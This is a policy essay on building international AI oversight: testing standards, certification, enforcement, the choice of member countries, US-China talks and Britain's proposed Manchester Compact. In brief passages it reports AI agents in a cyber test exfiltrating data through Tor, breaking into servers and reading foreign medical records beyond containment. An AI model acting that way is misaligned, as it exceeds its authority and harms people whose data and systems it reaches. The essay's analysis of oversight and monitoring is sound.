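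UK AISI's cyber test would probably have passed an audit too, because staff were following the plan. The problem was the plan itself, which included switching off the developers' cyber filters and giving the agents internet access. Continuous monitoring did better. UK AISI says that on July 28 its security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then the agents had already acted against real people, so the monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

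Certifying developers' processes would have helped least with weak safeguards. Outsiders found the weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT Agent by attacking them. A certificate could require developers to invite such attacks and fix the weaknesses they reveal, but it could not show whether the next attack would work.

Process certification is worth having for containment, monitoring and incident reporting, as long as assessors try to break the systems they certify. Assessing dangerous abilities and safeguards still requires testing the model.

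### Which jobs the science can support

Writing standards is the furthest along of the four jobs of oversight, if the standards cover how to run a test and what to report. The institutes have already agreed on some of this. They have much less basis for setting the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to sell.

Testing is also useful now, though it is better at finding danger than at ruling it out. If testers watch a model break into a realistic copy of a company's network, and the record shows that it didn't cheat, they know it can. A failure is weaker evidence, because the testers may have given the model too few tokens, a poor prompt or a misnamed file. Comparisons between models hold up fairly well when one team tests them all under the same conditions, and they don't depend on where anyone sets a threshold. In July 2026, for example, UK AISI and CAISI jointly concluded that Kimi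 K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

Certification can begin with developers' processes. An assessor could certify that a developer monitors its agents, contains its tests and reports incidents on time. The certificate would expire after a short period, and the assessor would make surprise checks. For models, a new body could publish test results marked as provisional, along with the test conditions and margin of error. It shouldn't certify a model as safe on present evidence, because a buyer would read the certificate as a promise that no tester can make.

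Enforcement needs the strongest evidence, since a mistake can wrongly block a developer's launch or leave the public exposed. A regulator could reasonably act if two institutes had each shown that a model has a dangerous ability, or if a developer had failed to keep its agents contained. A ban based on a score of 63% on a 100-task test would be much harder to defend, especially if the developer presented another institute's score of 55% in court.

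## Which countries would belong

A finding that a model is dangerous is more convincing when two institutes that answer to different governments confirm it. Membership would depend on who founds the body. The United States could set it up and invite others to join. A group of willing states could start it without the United States or China, or both countries could be members from the beginning.

### The case for each membership

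A US-led body would cover most of the important models from the start. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American, so one government could order them to show inspectors their unreleased models. The body could also start quickly if it grew out of CAISI and its existing partner institutes. Constantin reports that OpenAI tried to make this idea acceptable abroad in its September plan by proposing that the standards not favour particular companies, countries or business models.

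China is the obvious missing member. Its leading open models trail closed frontier models by only months in cyber abilities, so a US-led body that kept a dangerous hacking model off the market would give defenders some time but not end the threat.

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue that a coalition of countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states could start an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Both worked on the UN advisory body that preceded the UN's current scientific panel. Their agency would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, share information about risks and help governments build regulators, but would not license every model. They consider the United States and China indispensable later, but don't want them to "hold the entire process hostage" now.

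They also argue that the main struggle is between governments and private companies, wherever those companies are from. That view does not fit well with the events of June, when the US government cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes a resulting "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. Fear of another cut-off is probably a better argument for a coalition than distrust of companies.

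A body that included both powers would cover nearly every frontier developer, and it is the only one of the three options that would directly address each power's fear of slowing down while the other raced ahead. It may be the slowest option, depending on what the body has to do. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. The next month, after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, they and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They were able to agree so quickly because they left out underground tests, which they had never agreed how to inspect. More than 100 countries later joined the ban, though France and China refused.

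| | US-led body | Coalition without the US or China | Both from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months for a voluntary network; longer if Congress has to act | Shared tests could start soon; trade measures would take years | Possibly quick for incident warnings; very slow for inspections |
| Frontier models covered | Most leading closed models; Chinese ones mainly when sold in the US | Few before release; open models afterwards | Nearly all civilian models |
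| Acceptance elsewhere | Doubtful among allies, poor in China | Good among members; little hold on either power | Potentially the widest, though small states may resent rules that two powers wrote |

### The United States and China in late 2026

The US government opposes new international bodies for AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that the US would press G20 members not to create any. Trump opposed global regulation again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19 (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration wants other countries to follow its lead on AI policy, even though it is divided at home. A network in which other institutes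 adopt CAISI's methods might suit the administration, since no foreign government would get a vote on rules for American developers.

The administration has been more flexible with China than its speeches suggest. In May, after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Negotiators discussed AI alongside trade in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington.

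After that visit, each government published its own version of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The agreement set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue, although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The difference in names is harmless, but neither government's sentence on the channel defines an incident. It is therefore unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about an American agent that broke into a Chinese company's server and took nothing.

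Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China had launched the dialogue (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). On November 19 Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but the site is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence of a settled deal.

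The same report notes that the United States tightened limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. Rivals can run a hotline in those conditions, as they did in 1963, but letting the other side's inspectors into a data centre would take much more trust.

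China has also proposed an organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China presented the organisation largely as a way to spread AI's benefits to poorer countries and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. This differs from testing unreleased models, and China already helps set standards through ISO. At a conference in Shanghai the following year, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

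Chinese officials have welcomed talks with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)), but that doesn't mean they would accept American leadership. Asia Times describes commentators in China who think Washington sought the talks because it feared falling behind, and who expect that more American restrictions would make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. These commentators don't speak for the government, but Xi wants relations based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". He seems unlikely to place DeepSeek under a US-run body, as OpenAI's suggestion in May would have required, and American developers would be just as reluctant to answer to a body in Shanghai.

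### Britain's Manchester Compact

In September, Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the two sides (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at the Miami summit in December 2026, and Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI over the following year.

He set out four guardrails on November 30, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it. UK AISI was due to publish details of new international standards before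 the Miami summit.

Politico compares the plan with what Gordon Brown did in 2009, according to a Greek summary, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). Brown chaired the G20 after the financial crisis, and its leaders created the Financial Stability Board at their London summit that April. But banks had been failing on both sides of the Atlantic, and the US government wanted the board. The G20 also works by consensus, so one member can block an agreement. That may be why Burnham is asking for principles and technical standards instead of a new organisation. A White House that rejects new bodies might still accept a compact.

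China may object to the guardrail on bad actors. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published, Burnham tells a parliamentary committee that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". Leading Chinese developers release open weights to everyone, so nobody can limit those models to good actors. China would see the compact as an attack on its companies if it treated open release as a safety failure, but ignoring open models would leave attackers one of the easiest ways to get a capable model.

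Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported that AI was not a priority for him. Enikos describes divisions within the government and a tight timetable. Burnham's interest seems to have grown after warnings from UK AISI, which suggested in a letter of November 29 that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said it was highly uncertain about this.

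Britain has a better claim than most countries to the role of broker because of UK AISI. But the White House interrupted the institute's supply of unreleased American models for 17 days in September. Because Britain depends so much on one side, it would have trouble convincing the other that it is neutral.

### Why an ally might refuse an American certificate

Suppose an American, industry-funded body certifies a model and a hospital in Seoul wants to use it. South Korea's health minister would have to defend a decision made abroad, with the developer's money, by people who probably tested the model mostly in English. If the model then gave dangerous advice in Korean, voters would blame the minister.

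Nguyen and colleagues add that the public, in the United States and elsewhere, would distrust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear. Many people worry more about their jobs, privacy and inequality than about pathogens. A minister could have a sound certificate of a model's biological safety and still not know whether the model leaks patients' records.

After the unexplained restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, allies could reasonably ask whether the US government had also influenced a model's test result. The EU would also have a legal problem, because under current law the Commission could use an American certificate as evidence but could not substitute it for its own judgement.

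As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments and public-interest organisations from the start, and protecting funding for tests of privacy and other rights. They argue that this would help American companies sell abroad, where they compete with cheaper systems built to other standards. A certificate would do little to help those sales if nobody outside the United States respected it.

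Board seats alone might give allied governments little influence, since four of them on a board of 15 could lose every vote 11 to 4. They would gain more from specific rights, such as ordering a test in their own language, seeing the full record of any test behind a certificate, and publishing a dissent. Someone would also have to choose which four got seats. Giving them to the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan would leave out Australia, whose health statistics an American agent had already read. Congress might also object to letting foreign officials vote on rules for American companies, in which case a right to information would be easier to obtain than a vote.

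Public-interest groups would need staff as well as seats, because an organisation with one privacy specialist can't check the work of five developers' engineers. The protected funding for staff therefore matters at least as much as the seats.

### What a coalition could do on its own

A coalition that included the EU could use an existing law, the AI Act. If the Commission restricted a model under the Act, Australia, Canada and Norway could agree to stop buying that model for government use. They would not need their own power to investigate developers. The developer would lose sales in several markets at once, but those losses probably would not outweigh an order from its own government.

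Governments could afford to share a testing institute. UK AISI costs roughly $80 million a year, so a similar institute funded by 32 governments would cost each an average of $2.5 million a year, though in practice Germany would pay far more than Moldova. The institute's staff could test open Chinese models on the day of release, but they might be able to test closed American models only through the public product.

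Incident reports might be the most useful thing for members to share, because the evidence is often on the victim's computers. An agent that probes a health database in Australia, a university in Canada and a bank in Singapore leaves unusual records in each country. By comparing those records, the three countries might recognise the same methods and question the likely developer within days. Burnham said organisations in Britain reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. However, an agent can hide its origin, so members would sometimes not know whose model had attacked them.

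A coalition without the United States could do very little about a model it never sees. OpenAI said in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The coalition could not check that claim, inspect the company's US data centres or read its internal logs. It also could not find out how capable the unreleased models were, or whether a paused model had already helped to design its successor.

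The AI Act has a gap here too. Under its preamble, a model that a developer uses only internally does not count as being on the EU market, as long as its use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An agent that read European medical records would arguably affect people's rights, but the Commission would be making that argument after the records had been read.

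Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London. If Britain joined the coalition and passed a suitable law, its inspectors could visit the staff who build some of the world's best models. The inspectors would have to use that power carefully, since Google could move sensitive work to California.

### Countries that cannot test

Chesterman and Hall point out that most states can't regulate frontier AI meaningfully and will import rules and tools that others designed. Under a US-led body, these states might get reliable access to American models in return for following the rules. China offers partnerships and open models that nobody can switch off from abroad. Nothing obvious stops a government from accepting both, and a small country may do best by keeping both suppliers interested.

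Members of a coalition should at least get test reports, early warnings and help judging contracts. Burnham has said he is opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries, which could help them well before anyone agrees on a charter. The offer would be more useful if it included training, so that an engineer from Barbados, for example, could spend a year at the institute and go home able to spot a weak test.

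A government without testers can still check some of what it hears. Suppose UK AISI reports that a model refuses nearly all requests for help with fraud. Barbados could ask for the records and choose 50 of the runs at random. If the institute had graded one run in ten wrongly, the chance that the sample contained at least one mistake would be

1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 0.995,

or more than 99%. Reading 50 transcripts takes a careful person a few days and needs no special computers. Barbados would have to pick the runs itself, because an institute with something to hide would send its best ones.

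Barbados could also repeat the test on an open model, using rented computers and Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. A matching score would show that the method works as described, though Barbados would still have to trust the institute about closed models. For a model already on sale, officials could write requests in Bajan, the local creole, for the institute to test, including a few that they had seen the model handle badly. If the institute found no problems with those few, officials would have reason to doubt its testing.

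None of this works for a secret result about an unreleased model. In that case, the best protection is to hear from two institutes whose governments have little reason to cover for each other. If CAISI and a Chinese institute both warned about the same American model, Barbados could take the warning seriously. If only the Chinese institute warned about it, Barbados would need someone else to run the test, and only the developer or the US government could allow that.
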